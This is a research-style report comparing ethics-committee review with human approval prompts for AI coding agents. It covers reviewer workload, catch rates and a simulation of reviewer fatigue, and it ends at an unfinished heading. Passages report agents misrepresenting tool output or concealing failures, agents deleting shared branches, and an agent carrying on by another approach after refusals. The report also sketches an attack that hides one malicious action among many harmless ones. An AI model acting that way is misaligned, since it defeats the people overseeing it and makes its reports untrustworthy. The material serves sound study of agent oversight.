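# What research on ethics committees predicts about human approval of AI agent actions at scale

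## Ethics committees and agent approval prompts: how each works

An ethics committee must approve research on people before the research starts. It is called a research ethics committee in Britain and an institutional review board in the United States. Medical researchers have worked under such committees for about half a century. Since the 1970s, other researchers have studied how much the committees have to read, how often they disagree, how long they take, and whether they examine what they approve.

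Companies that build AI agents now ask people for approval too. An AI agent is a program that works through a task on its own, with a language model choosing each step. Many agents stop before a risky step until somebody clicks "yes". The doctors and laypeople on an ethics committee and the programmer approving an agent's step all look at a proposal before anything happens and can stop it. If the weak points of committee review come from that arrangement and have little to do with medicine, then studies of committees should help predict where agent approval will fail and which fixes will work.

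### What an ethics committee does

Ethics committees grew out of medical scandals. *Institutional Review Boards* (1998), a report by the US health department's inspector general, names several: the experiments revealed at the Nuremberg trials, the promotional distribution of thalidomide, which left many children with birth defects, and a New York hospital where doctors gave cancer cells to chronically ill and senile patients. In 1966 Henry Beecher published an article citing 22 cases of questionable ethics in medical schools and hospitals. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, and formal requirements for review boards followed.

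US rules require an ethics committee to have at least five members. One must have mainly scientific interests, one mainly nonscientific interests, and one must have no other tie to the institution. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) describes 67 English committees under a national body, the Health Research Authority. Each has up to eighteen expert and lay members, who meet once a month and consider about six studies in four hours.

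Members read documents, nearly all of them written by the applicant. The main one is the protocol, the detailed plan of the research. The applicant also submits the consent form and any recruitment advertisements. Members ask whether the likely benefits justify the risks, whether the consent form explains those risks clearly, whether the advertisements mislead, and whether the researchers have chosen participants fairly. English committees use a template with ten headings, which also covers the scientific design and the suitability of the research team. The researchers can attend the meeting to answer questions.

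The committee then gives one of three basic verdicts. A favourable opinion lets the research begin, and an unfavourable one stops it. The most common verdict, according to Trace and Kolstoe, is a provisional opinion. The committee lists its concerns and the changes it wants, then waits for the researchers to respond before giving a final verdict.

All of this is initial review, in which the board decides whether a plan is acceptable. Follow-up review begins once the research is under way. The board then considers periodic reports, changes to the plan and reports of harm, and decides whether the plan is still acceptable given what has happened to the people in the study. When the HHS Office of Inspector General wrote, US boards had to re-examine each study at intervals that matched its risk, and at least once a year.

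### One drug trial, from application to harm report

Suppose a British university hospital wants to test whether a familiar heart drug also slows kidney disease. The hospital is the trial's sponsor, the organisation responsible for it. New rules for drug trials took effect on 28 April 2026, and the Health Research Authority's *The approvals process for applications* sets out the steps.

The hospital sends a single application to both an ethics committee and the drug regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Staff have seven days to confirm that the paperwork is complete. The committee then discusses the trial at a full meeting, and the hospital must hear the outcome within 30 days of that confirmation.

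At the meeting the members like the trial but find two faults. The information sheet mentions the risk of fainting only on its last page, and the protocol doesn't say what will happen to a participant whose kidneys get worse. So the committee sends the hospital a request for further information, the newer name for a provisional opinion. Under the 2026 rules, the committee can give a favourable opinion at this stage, with or without conditions, or ask for more information, but it can't refuse the trial outright. The older list of verdicts still applies to research that doesn't test a drug. *The approvals process for non-CTIMPs*, the Health Research Authority's guidance for those studies, includes both "provisional" and "unfavourable" among the first verdicts.

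The hospital has 60 days to reply, and it may change only what the committee raised. If the 60 days run out without an extension, the committee issues an unfavourable opinion. Otherwise, it decides within ten days of receiving a complete reply. It can now refuse, and the hospital could appeal within 28 days. The hospital rewrites the sheet, adds the missing procedure and gets a favourable opinion. The MHRA agrees, and the trial begins.

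A year later recruitment is slow, and the hospital wants to admit patients over 80. Such a change used to be called an amendment and is now officially a "modification". It needs fresh approval if it is substantial. The Health Research Authority's *Update to amendment terminology* defines a substantial modification as one likely to have a substantial impact on participants' safety or rights or on the reliability of the data. Older patients faint more easily, so this change is substantial. The hospital submits it with its documents and gets an outcome within 35 days of validation, according to *The approvals process for modifications amendments*. The committee can again approve, approve with conditions, or ask for more information.

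Then a participant nearly dies of a liver reaction that wasn't listed among the drug's known effects. *Safety Reporting*, a guidance page on the conduct of trials, says the hospital has seven days to report a life-threatening reaction like this. Since April 2026, such reports and the annual safety reports on drug trials have gone only to the MHRA, which contacts the ethics committee if it spots an ethical problem, as the Health Research Authority explains in *Safety reporting*. The committee that weighed the risk at the start may therefore learn about the harm indirectly. If the hospital takes an urgent safety measure, such as stopping the higher dose that same day, it tells the committee directly. The hospital must give the committee and the MHRA written notice within seven days, and any change to the trial's documents then goes through as another modification. In studies without a drug,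 researchers must still tell the committee within 15 days about any serious event that was unexpected and that the research caused.

Most follow-up paperwork is more routine than this. The RECOVERY trial, a large British trial of treatments for COVID-19, publishes its quarterly reports on unexpected serious reactions. For the 17 quarters from the start of 2022 to March 2026, 16 of the entries read "none reported".

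### What an agent does, and what can stop it

Approval prompts are most developed in software agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The language model inside an agent acts only through tools, which run a command on the developer's computer, edit a file or send a message. Each use of a tool is one agent action. Most actions are harmless, but some are not. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log, including an agent that deleted branches of shared code after misreading an instruction and another that attempted changes to a live production database.

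A permission prompt lets a person allow or refuse one action before it runs. A typical example in Anthropic's documentation is titled "Bash command" (Bash is a program for running typed commands). It shows a short description, "Run the test suite", followed by the command itself, `npm test`, and the question whether to proceed. The developer can say yes, say yes and stop the prompts for this kind of command, say yes and hand later decisions to an automated check, or say no. Most prompts also let the developer attach a comment. If the developer comments on a refusal, the agent receives the comment as the reason and uses it as it continues working.

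The second of those answers creates an allow rule, a standing setting that lets a class of actions run without asking. Claude Code saves the rule with the project, so it still applies in later sessions. The rule's wording determines how much it allows. `Bash(git log *)` covers a harmless command that reads the project's history, while `Bash(git *)` covers every git command, including those that overwrite that history. Developers can also write ask rules, which force a prompt, and deny rules, which block an action. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match, so a narrow allow rule can't override a broad deny rule.

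With plan approval, the developer reviews a larger unit of work. The agent studies the project, writes a plan and changes no source code until the developer accepts it. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes three basic choices: the developer can accept the plan and let the work run with few interruptions, accept it but review each edit, or send the agent back to keep planning, which is similar to an ethics committee's provisional opinion.

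A sandbox limits what a command can reach once it runs, whether or not anybody approved it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that the sandbox determines what Codex is technically able to do, while the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. By default, Codex on a developer's machine can change files only in the current workspace and has no network access. It works freely within those limits and asks before going beyond them.

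Finally, automated checks use a second model, often called a classifier, to review actions in the person's place. Recent versions of Claude Code start in "auto mode", which works this way, unless the developer or employer chooses otherwise. Codex offers a reviewer agent as an option.

### One coding task, from the plan to the fiftieth command

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to refactor a web application's login system, which means reorganising the code without changing what it does. She has chosen Manual mode, in which the agent asks before most edits and commands. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) use almost the same example in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and note that one such task can trigger dozens of prompts.

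She starts with a plan. The agent reads the code and proposes splitting one large file into three, updating the tests and removing an outdated library. She accepts the plan and chooses to review the edits herself.

Claude Code shows a developer its first edit as a diff, with the old lines beside the new. The first two edits look right, and at the third she allows edits for the rest of the session. A prompt then appears for `npm test`. She will see that command all afternoon, so she picks "don't ask again". Claude Code's searches through her files have never prompted her, because it treats a fixed set of read-only commands as safe. By the thirtieth command, most actions scroll past without needing her approval. When a prompt appears for installing a new library, she allows it once.

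The fiftieth command is `find . -name '*.tmp' -delete`, which removes every file in the project whose name ends in ".tmp". In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts for approval every time, because an ordinary allow rule can't cover a `find` command that deletes. The prompt has the same layout as the one for the tests. The plan she approved an hour ago didn't mention temporary files, and the text of the command doesn't show whether deleting them is safe. If another program keeps half-finished work in ".tmp" files, the right answer is no. Wang and colleagues use a nearly identical example, deleting temporary files from a project, to show that some decisions require knowledge of the user's project and way of working.

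With other settings, she would have seen different prompts. By default, Codex would have deleted the files without prompting her, because they are inside the workspace, but would have prompted her before installing the library, because that needs network access. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier would have judged the deletion, and she would probably have seen neither prompt.

### What people approve, and how much they are told

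Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026, along with 59 academic papers and 26 security add-ons. Fifteen of the 21 products pause for human approval while the agent is running, 16 let people set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let them write rules. The counts rest on public documents, so they miss any undisclosed safeguards. One researcher classified most of the sample, and a second spot-checked the classifications.

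People usually approve one command or one call to an outside service at a time. Less often, they approve larger units. Users of Devin, an agent that takes on whole programming jobs, approve its plan and later the finished code. An academic prototype lets people approve several related actions in one batch.

Products also differ in what triggers a prompt. Some show one before every action, some only when an action would leave the sandbox, and some when a command matches a list of dangerous patterns. A few products accept only yes or no as an answer. The most common design can also save the answer, so that one "yes" can cover every later action of the same kind. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the person edit an action before approving it, and Devin lets the person comment on its plans.

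The survey also recorded what the person sees at the moment of decision:

| What the person sees | Where the survey found it |
|---|---|
| A bare question, with no context | ChatGPT Actions; Manus by default |
| The raw text of the command or call | Claude Code's command prompts; most add-ons |
| The command and an explanation of its risk | Gemini CLI, when the agent requests wider permissions; Microsoft Agent Framework |
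| A diff of the changed files | Claude Code's file edits; Devin's review of finished code |
| A plan in outline | Devin |
| A summary that opens to show more detail | Cursor's administrator settings; GitHub Copilot's agent mode |

More detailed displays mostly appear with the less common kinds of approval. A file edit comes with a diff and a plan comes with an outline, but the everyday prompt for a single command typically shows one line of raw text. A programmer can often judge that line, but someone who doesn't write code usually can't. Wang and colleagues describe people who get only the question as "essentially guessing".

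## Why committee evidence might apply to agents, and where it might not

The kidney trial and the login system have little in common apart from the position of whoever says yes. The argument for applying committee research to agents starts from that shared position:

1. Both systems require approval in advance from people with limited attention.
2. Most of the requests those people see are harmless.
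3. The people depend on the proposer's description of what will happen.
4. They seldom learn that they approved something they should have refused.
5. Committee review weakened under these conditions.
6. So the review of agent actions should weaken too.

Applying evidence about ethics committees to AI agents is an argument by analogy, and it can fail in two ways. A condition that held for committees might not hold for agents, or committees might have weakened for some other reason that has no counterpart in software.

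### Earlier comparisons

Several authors have compared ethics committees with AI oversight. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) compared them with a rule at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, that required authors to describe the wider effects of their research. Committees look mainly at direct effects on participants, and much less at what other people later do with the results. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024) drew on interviews about the internal boards that some companies use to approve algorithms, and concluded that the design of ethics committees doesn't suit the long-term monitoring that deployed AI needs.

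*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a full comparison. It pairs features of committee review with possible features of AI governance, matching review before a study begins to review before publication or licensing, and continuing oversight to monitoring after deployment. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues aim to give researchers a formal power to stop military use of their work. A forum post, *What would an IRB-like policy for AI experiments look like*, proposes similar review for experiments on AI systems that may matter morally or strategically, though its author doesn't think approval must be compulsory.

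*When a Human-in-the-Loop Amplifies the Risk of Misalignment*, an article in *Ethics & Human Research*, is about ethics committees that use language models to sort applications by risk. It argues that adding a human reviewer can introduce new errors, for instance when the reviewer relies too heavily on the model.

Most of these papers treat the committee as a design that AI governance might borrow. How committees behave when they have too much paperwork is more relevant to a developer who approves one command after another.

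### Do the conditions hold for agents?

Limited attention is the condition that most clearly holds for people approving agent actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what a conscientious user would have to track: the agent's plan, its current state, its earlier actions and the tools it picks, all changing faster than anyone can read. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

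Ethics committees approve research in advance, so the analogy covers only agent actions that wait for a person's approval. Many actions never reach a person, because an allow rule, a sandbox or a classifier deals with them first. An agent might also ask only after it has done something irreversible, which *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls "notification rather than control".

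Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a summary of research by Anthropic, describes most agent actions as low-risk and reversible. Ethics committees also see mostly harmless paperwork once a study is under way. An official at one US committee counted 53 harm reports over two meetings, and none led to any change, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. But English committees usually ask for changes to new applications, so a member who opens one expects to find something wrong.

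When dangerous requests are rare, a reviewer can be right almost every time without paying attention. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, someone who approves everything without reading will be right 999 times out of a thousand, but their catch rate will be zero, where the catch rate is the share of dangerous requests that reviewers refuse.

Ethics committees depend on researchers' descriptions of their own work, and this problem applies only partly to people approving agent actions. Researchers promise in a protocol what they will do, and committees have few ways to check that they do it. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that US committees rarely visited research sites and relied on researchers to report changes. In an earlier inquiry, it had found a medical device implanted in three times as many people as the committee had approved. Developers take less on trust when they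 answer a permission prompt, because if they approve `npm test`, the computer runs `npm test`.

The command doesn't show its consequence, as with the ".tmp" files. Any prose the agent adds, such as a plan or a summary, is a description, just as a protocol is. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents misrepresented the output of their tools or concealed failures. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of respondents had doubted whether an agent was really doing what it claimed.

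A series of commands can also add up to something nobody would have approved. Committee officials call a similar problem "protocol creep", when drug doses or participant numbers gradually exceed what the committee accepted. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared four approval displays in a study with 80 volunteers. The fullest display linked each request to the agent's earlier actions, since a reviewer who sees only the latest command can't tell what the series adds up to.

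The condition about feedback applies less strongly to agents. Ethics committees heard little about their own mistakes. In large US trials of the 1990s, independent boards monitored incoming data for harm, but they reported to sponsors and researchers and seldom to the ethics committees. Some committee officials learned from the press that the drug regulator had acted against a researcher whose work they had approved. Developers often learn of their mistakes sooner. If a developer lets an agent delete the wrong folder, the next test may fail within a minute, though a leaked password might cause no visible trouble for months, or ever. Developers should therefore become somewhat better at catching damage that shows immediately. But they can also approve hundreds of harmless commands without checking them and see nothing go wrong, which teaches them to check less.

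The HHS Office of Inspector General called ethics committees' follow-up reviews "often hurried and superficial". Its staff held interviews and discussions with representatives of about 75 committees and visited six academic health centres, but they didn't audit committees or claim that abuse was widespread. Their evidence is about how much effort committees put into reviews, and they didn't count how many dangerous studies got past them.

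Sahoo and colleagues argue that committees have clearly reduced harm since the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left African American men with syphilis untreated for decades. They base this on how rare such abuses have become, and don't report what share of problems committees catch. Both accounts could be right, because a committee can deter the worst proposals simply by existing and still skim its annual reports.

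Volume wasn't the only pressure on committees. The HHS Office of Inspector General also found that committees lacked scientific expertise, that hospitals pushed members towards work that earned revenue, and that members disliked policing their colleagues. Some of this applies to agent users, who also lack expertise if they can't read code. They don't worry about offending a program, but they do come to trust one that keeps behaving well. The committee evidence doesn't separate these causes, so we can use it to predict the direction of the effect but not its size.

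### Which way the differences push

An ethics committee in England has about 40 minutes per study, and any member may notice what the others missed. A developer decides on a permission prompt alone, usually in seconds. This difference is a reason to expect weaker review of agents. The difference is smaller for follow-up paperwork, where US committees often relied on one member and the office staff. Some agent requests, such as running `npm test`, also need only a few seconds of review.

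Developers are less independent reviewers than committee members, which could make them either more lenient or more careful. A committee member gains nothing personally when a trial starts on time, while the developer wants the task finished. Mitchell and colleagues stress that the same person uses the agent for a goal and has to supervise it. One practitioner with three hours to deliver told Salerno and colleagues, "I'm not going to read anything." That pressure favours approval. On the other hand, the developer knows the project far better than a committee knows a hospital ward, and a bad command would often destroy her own work. This should make her more careful about her own files than about, for example, her employer's customers, who never see the prompt. Committees were never perfectly independent either, because their parent institutions wanted the income from industry trials and expected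 quick answers.

Agents also differ from the researchers who apply to ethics committees. Researchers have reputations to protect, learn what a committee will object to, and run a limited number of studies. An agent can produce its next request immediately, and may respond to a refusal by just trying another approach. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, which then carried on without asking. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. Review is likely to be weaker when there are more requests and when refusals are less final.

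Software is easier to check, though. A company can log every command and run planted tests, mixing known bad requests in with real ones to measure the catch rate. Doing that to a hospital's researchers would offend them and waste their time. A deny rule also works equally well at any hour. Agent review may therefore start out worse than committee review but be easier to fix.

How much harm weak review does depends most on whether the action can be undone. A study can permanently damage a patient's liver, whereas a developer with a recent backup can restore a file and so can sensibly skim a request to edit it. Practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they do consider whether they can undo an action. This difference predicts that people will give agent requests less attention and that the typical mistake will do less damage. It also means that a high approval rate proves little by itself.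 Review matters most for the minority of actions that nobody can undo, and reviewers have to recognize those actions when they come up.

### Plans resemble applications, and prompts resemble amendments

When a developer approves an agent's plan, the task is like a committee's initial review, because both concern a whole proposal. Answering permission prompts is more like follow-up review, since both involve a stream of smaller items about work that somebody has already accepted.

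*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) divides human approval into previewing plans and confirming single steps, much as ethics committees divide their reviews. A person confirms the next action if it is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope. An ethics committee would recognise such an action as a substantial modification.

People also seem to be more involved in plans than in individual actions. Anthropic estimated that Claude Code users make about 70% of the planning decisions in a session, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts.

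People send back plans more often than they reject single commands. This fits the comparison with ethics committees, but it doesn't prove that people look harder for danger in plans. A developer may send a plan back because she prefers a different library. Plans also contain more to disagree with than a single command does, and most commands should be approved.

The match is loose in other places too. Permission prompts come before an action, so they are much more like requests to modify a study than annual reports or reports of harm. The nearest equivalent of those reports is the developer's review of the finished code. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, found developers setting limits in advance, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it in real time and checking its work afterwards. Committees do hardly any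 real-time monitoring. Allow rules are a little like the categories of research that are exempt from review, except that developers write the rules themselves, often in the middle of a task.

A plan constrains an agent even less than a protocol constrains a researcher. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers nonetheless tend to treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. Many sessions have no plan approval, so the prompts must also serve as the initial review, for which they are poorly suited.

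### Five predictions

Most of the agent evidence, including Anthropic's large study of permission prompts, predates the predictions below. A match between the two would show that one explanation fits both fields, but not that anyone could have forecast the agent results from committee research alone. Testing that would require fixing the predictions before the next study begins.

| Prediction | Observation that would refute it |
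|---|---|
| Attention to each request falls as the number of requests rises. | Late in a long session, people spend as long on each request as they did early on, and catch as many planted tests. |
| Follow-up items become perfunctory first. | People miss equally obvious dangers as often, and as early, in plans as in permission prompts. |
| Reviewers differ more in their reasons than in their verdicts. | People who judge the same requests give similar reasons but split on whether to approve. |
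| Delay drives people to avoid review. | People who face more interruption turn prompts off no more often than other people do. |
| Reforms improve speed more readily than detection. | Reforms that leave a person deciding raise the catch rate as often as they save time. |

The prediction about attention needs a shape as well as a direction. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges perfectly up to a capacity of *C* requests and then gets worse:

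reliability at request *n* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, the simulated reviewer's reliability falls to 50% by the 50th request and reaches its floor of 20% at the 65th. More oversight made the simulated system less safe. When this reviewer checked every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer checked only the 64% of actions with the highest risk scores. Turan assumed the decline and didn't measure it in people, so the simulation shows what the prediction would imply but isn't evidence that it is true. However, Anthropic's testers did catch fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions.

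Perfunctory approval means approving something without examining it closely enough to find a reason to refuse. It should appear first in the review of follow-up items, because they are smaller, more alike and nearly always harmless, and belong to a project somebody has already approved. A fair test has to put the same danger in a plan and in a follow-up prompt. Comparing the rejection rates for plans and prompts isn't enough, because nobody knows how many of either should have been rejected.

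Two reviewers can agree on most verdicts by chance. If each approves 97% of requests at random, they will agree about 94% of the time. Their reasons can vary more, because one developer may allow a command because of the sandbox and another because it looked familiar. Any comparison of agreement on verdicts with agreement on reasons therefore has to correct both for chance, and it should include many contested requests. Turan had three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk label 125 agent actions. Their agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance, so the prediction could well fail for hard cases.

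Approval prompts are much easier to avoid than committee review, so avoidance should be more common with agents. One computer-security researcher quoted in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) described waiting "like three months" for a committee. An agent user loses a few seconds at each of many prompts and can turn them off with a setting. Some checks save time, however. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 participants finished tasks 13.54% faster when they could confirm intermediate steps than when they confirmed only at the end, and 81% preferred the intermediate checks. The prediction of more avoidance therefore applies to checks that take more time than they appear to save.

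Speed is easy to improve because everyone can see delays, but detection is harder because missed dangers usually leave no trace in the approval record, and organisations have to plant tests to find them. A reform can also reduce both effort and protection. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people who set standing rules in advance saw fewer prompts than people who approved every action, but also blocked fewer of the actions that went beyond their instructions. The prediction applies only to reforms that leave the decision to a person, not to those that hand it to a classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

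## Workload: how much attention each decision gets

To test whether attention falls as requests pile up, we define workload as the number of items needing a decision per unit of reviewer time, such as new applications per hour of committee meeting or permission prompts per minute a developer spends reviewing them. An item can be anything from a long protocol to a one-line command.

A heavy workload, difficult work and a lack of expertise are easy to confuse because all three lead to backlogs and poor decisions, but they need different remedies. More time helps a committee with a crowded agenda, and it usually helps with a complicated trial. It doesn't help when nobody on the committee understands the method under review.

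Haule, Mloka and Aboud (2026), in *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, found these problems together at ten committees in Tanzania. They interviewed 15 members and 10 heads of office staff about reviewing health research that uses AI. Interviewees described too many applications and too few staff, and said that AI studies needed extra meetings and follow-up. One member said the committee couldn't meet regularly without money for members' stipends, so a lack of funding reduced the time available for review. The head of one office said staff could check that the forms were complete, but "evaluating algorithmic fairness or bias is beyond our capacity". A lighter workload would clear that office's backlog, but its staff still couldn't evaluate the algorithms.

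All of this is self-reported. Haule and colleagues didn't count items or time meetings, so their study is good evidence that reviewers feel overloaded but doesn't show how much time each application gets.

### Ninety-one items in two and a half hours

The best figures on time per item come from the United States in the 1990s. In 1998 the HHS Office of Inspector General found that initial reviews at the six academic health centres it visited had risen by an average of 42% in five years. Some of these boards were handling more than 2,000 protocols, and one was receiving about 200 harm reports a month. At many boards, staffing and budgets hadn't grown.

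The most recent meetings at the six sites typically lasted about two and a half hours. The average agenda listed 18 initial reviews, 9 expedited reviews (low-risk studies that the chair or one member decides on without the full board), 43 amendments and 21 harm reports. That makes 91 items in 150 minutes, or about 1.6 minutes each.

Boards spent most of their meeting time on new applications. For *Evaluation of NIH Implementation of Section 491*, Bell, Whiton and Connelly (1998) surveyed more than 2,000 people connected with 491 US boards. Chairs reported that a typical meeting spent 66% of its time on new applications, 7% on amendments and 6% on harm reports. If the six sites followed the same pattern, each of the 18 initial reviews got about five and a half minutes, each amendment about 15 seconds and each harm report about 26 seconds. This calculation is rough and combines two sources,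 but it helps explain why follow-up review was so hurried.

English committees have far more time, about 40 minutes per study. That figure covers full reviews of new studies, so the fairest comparison is with the American boards' 18 initial reviews alone. Even if the boards had spent the whole meeting on those 18, each review would have got 8.3 minutes, about a fifth of the English time.

| Committees | Items counted | Minutes of meeting per item |
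|---|---|---|
| Six US academic health centres, 1998 | All 91 items | 1.6 |
| The same six centres | 18 initial reviews, if they had filled the meeting | 8.3 |
| Busiest tenth of US boards, 1995 | Initial reviews by the full board | 3 |
| Least busy tenth of US boards, 1995 | Initial reviews by the full board | 21.3 |
| English committees, 2017 | About six studies in four hours | 40 |

The six centres were among the most heavily funded in the country, so their agendas reflect the workload of busy boards. A companion report by the HHS Office of Inspector General found that low-volume boards hadn't seen significant increases in applications. *Health Research Ethics Committees in South Africa 12 years into democracy* reported that the average number of protocols per meeting ranged from four to 30 across twelve committees.

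Much of this evidence is also self-reported. The sites supplied the 42% figure. The chairs in the survey by Bell and colleagues were recalling a typical meeting, and about a third of their figures on meeting length were estimates. Some of the most extreme examples have a firmer basis. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 1996 that drug inspectors had found a board that considered as many as 200 new and ongoing studies at one meeting, and that some boards had so many studies that they could spend only one or two minutes on each. The inspector general's office later checked on its recommendations and found that federal agencies had made only minimal progress in reducing the boards' workload, according to CancerNetwork's *Inspector General Office Report Finds Little Progress*.

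### One main reviewer, and a quiet committee

Most boards cope with their workload by assigning one or two members to study each application closely and report to the others, who then vote. Bell and colleagues found that 80% of US boards did this for initial reviews. *Composition and capacity of Institutional Review Boards*, a study from Addis Ababa, found that three of the four boards it examined did the same. Under Mid Michigan College's rules, the assigned reviewers lead the discussion, and the other members read only a summary unless they ask for the complete file.

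Under this arrangement, the time spent on an application in meetings understates how much attention it gets. *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees* put expert work on a new file at six hours outside the meeting, four of them spent assessing the study and writing a report. These numbers are also estimates, which committee members and staff agreed on from experience.

When a board relies on assigned reviewers, fewer people look for problems. On some boards the HHS Office of Inspector General studied, members discussed an application little or not at all unless an assigned reviewer raised a concern. GAO warned that the other members might be less prepared to spot problems. When Bell and colleagues asked members how they prepared for initial reviews, 36% said they read most protocols in depth, 37% said they became generally familiar with most of them, 13% said they scanned them,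 and 9% said they consulted them during the meeting.

Candilis, Lidz and colleagues (2012), in *The Silent Majority*, studied meetings at eight of the 25 leading US academic medical centres. Main reviewers and chairs contributed substantially to the discussions, while other members said little. The paper concluded that smaller boards might do the same work equally well. That may be right, but how much members talk is a poor measure of the problems they would catch. A lay member who speaks once a year may do so about a consent form that everyone else misread. Silence may also mean only that a proposal is straightforward, as *Institutional Review Board Assessment* points out.

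The main-reviewer system would lose little if the assigned reviewers used all the time that it saved the other members, but this didn't happen at the busiest boards. In the survey by Bell and colleagues, the least busy tenth of boards spent a total of 14.9 hours on each initial review, and members supplied 47% of that time, or about seven hours. The busiest tenth spent 7.1 hours, of which members supplied 26%, or less than two hours, and office staff supplied about half. The busiest boards therefore spent about half as much total time on each review, but their members spent only about a quarter as much.

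### A simple model of attention

A small formula makes the effect of workload easier to see. It is an illustration with an invented constant, and nobody has fitted it to real committees. Suppose a reviewer has *T* minutes for *n* items and divides the time evenly:

*t* = *T* / *n*

catch rate = 1 − exp(−*t* / *τ*)

The constant *τ* (tau) sets how quickly the reviewer finds a danger. After *τ* minutes on a dangerous item, the reviewer has a 63% chance of having spotted it. Each extra minute raises that chance, but by less than the minute before.

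If a meeting lasts 150 minutes and *τ* is five minutes, 6 items get 25 minutes each and the catch rate is 99.3%. With 91 items, each gets 1.65 minutes and the catch rate falls to 28%. To keep the catch rate at 90%, the reviewer would need 11.5 minutes per item and could take only 13 items.

In this model, adding harmless items makes a reviewer more likely to miss a dangerous one. If one of six items is dangerous, the reviewer will almost certainly find it. Adding 85 harmless items lowers the chance to 28%, even though the dangerous item is just as easy to spot. So when a developer adds an unnecessary prompt, it takes the reviewer a second to dismiss and may also use up attention that a later prompt needs.

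The formula also separates workload from difficulty, because workload changes *t* and difficulty changes *τ*. If a danger takes 20 minutes to find instead of five, even the reviewer with six items catches only 71%. If the dangers are obvious and *τ* is one minute, the reviewer with 91 items catches 81%. Missing expertise, as in the Tanzanian office that couldn't assess an algorithm, needs another term that limits the catch rate however much time the reviewer has.

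Splitting time evenly is the best policy only if every item looks equally risky. Real reviewers skim what looks safe, so they do better than the formula predicts when their first impressions are accurate and worse when a danger looks routine. The formula also assumes that reviewers miss things independently, so that ten members with five minutes each catch as much as one member with fifty. In practice, one person with fifty minutes can follow an argument through a long protocol, while ten people bring different knowledge but may all skip the same appendix. A developer answering prompts alone doesn't have fifty minutes for each one or other reviewers to help.

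### Agent oversight as a limited capacity

The formula above assumes that the last item gets the same quality of attention as the first. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan drops that assumption by simulating a reviewer who tires after a set number of requests, regardless of how many minutes they take. Turan takes this idea from earlier work on when software should hand decisions to people and applies it to coding agents.

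The simulation starts with a guard, a program that gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Fixed rules score the clear cases, and a language model scores the rest. Actions below a chosen threshold run automatically, and the others go to the reviewer. A dangerous action can get through if the guard scores it below the threshold or if the tired reviewer approves it. A lower threshold reduces the guard's mistakes but sends the reviewer more requests. Turan tried every threshold to find the one that let through the least danger overall.

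Turan labelled the study's 125 coding-agent actions by hand: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones that should be blocked. The last two groups counted as dangerous. Many cases were hard on purpose. Some hid a deletion command in encoded text, while others looked alarming but were harmless, such as deleting a folder of downloaded code that the developer can download again.

| Requests the reviewer can handle before tiring | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the best threshold | Danger that gets through at that threshold | Danger that gets through if the reviewer sees everything |
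|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At all three capacities, asking the reviewer about every action was worse than asking about roughly two thirds of them. But when Turan's calculation ignored fatigue, the best policy was to send the reviewer almost everything. That calculation set a penalty of 50 points for running an action that should have been blocked, 5 points for skipping a needed approval and 1 point for asking about a safe action. A company that designs its prompts as if the reviewer never tires will also tend to ask about almost everything.

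Capacity mattered more than the threshold. For a reviewer who could handle 25 requests, switching from full review to the best threshold cut the danger that got through by 15 percentage points. Doubling capacity to 50, with the best threshold for that capacity, cut it by another 20 points.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. Turan simulated this with a cautious guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer. After 50 harmless actions, the reviewer had seen about 44 requests, well over a capacity of 25, and the attack succeeded 40% of the time. A more selective guard, which sent only 26% of routine actions, delayed the attack but didn't stop it. The reviewer began to tire after about 100 harmless actions, and after about 250 the attack's success rate reached its maximum of roughly 80%.

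Turan assumed that reviewers tire, but the simulated reviewer never takes a break to recover. Each request also uses the same amount of attention, although glancing at `npm test` surely takes less than reading a long deletion script. Two thirds of the test actions were dangerous, whereas most real requests are harmless, so the percentages in the table shouldn't be read as forecasts for a working developer.

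The simulation shows that a company can't assume more human review is safer. That depends on how many requests a person can examine properly, which the company has to measure.

### Can experienced reviewers work faster without missing more?

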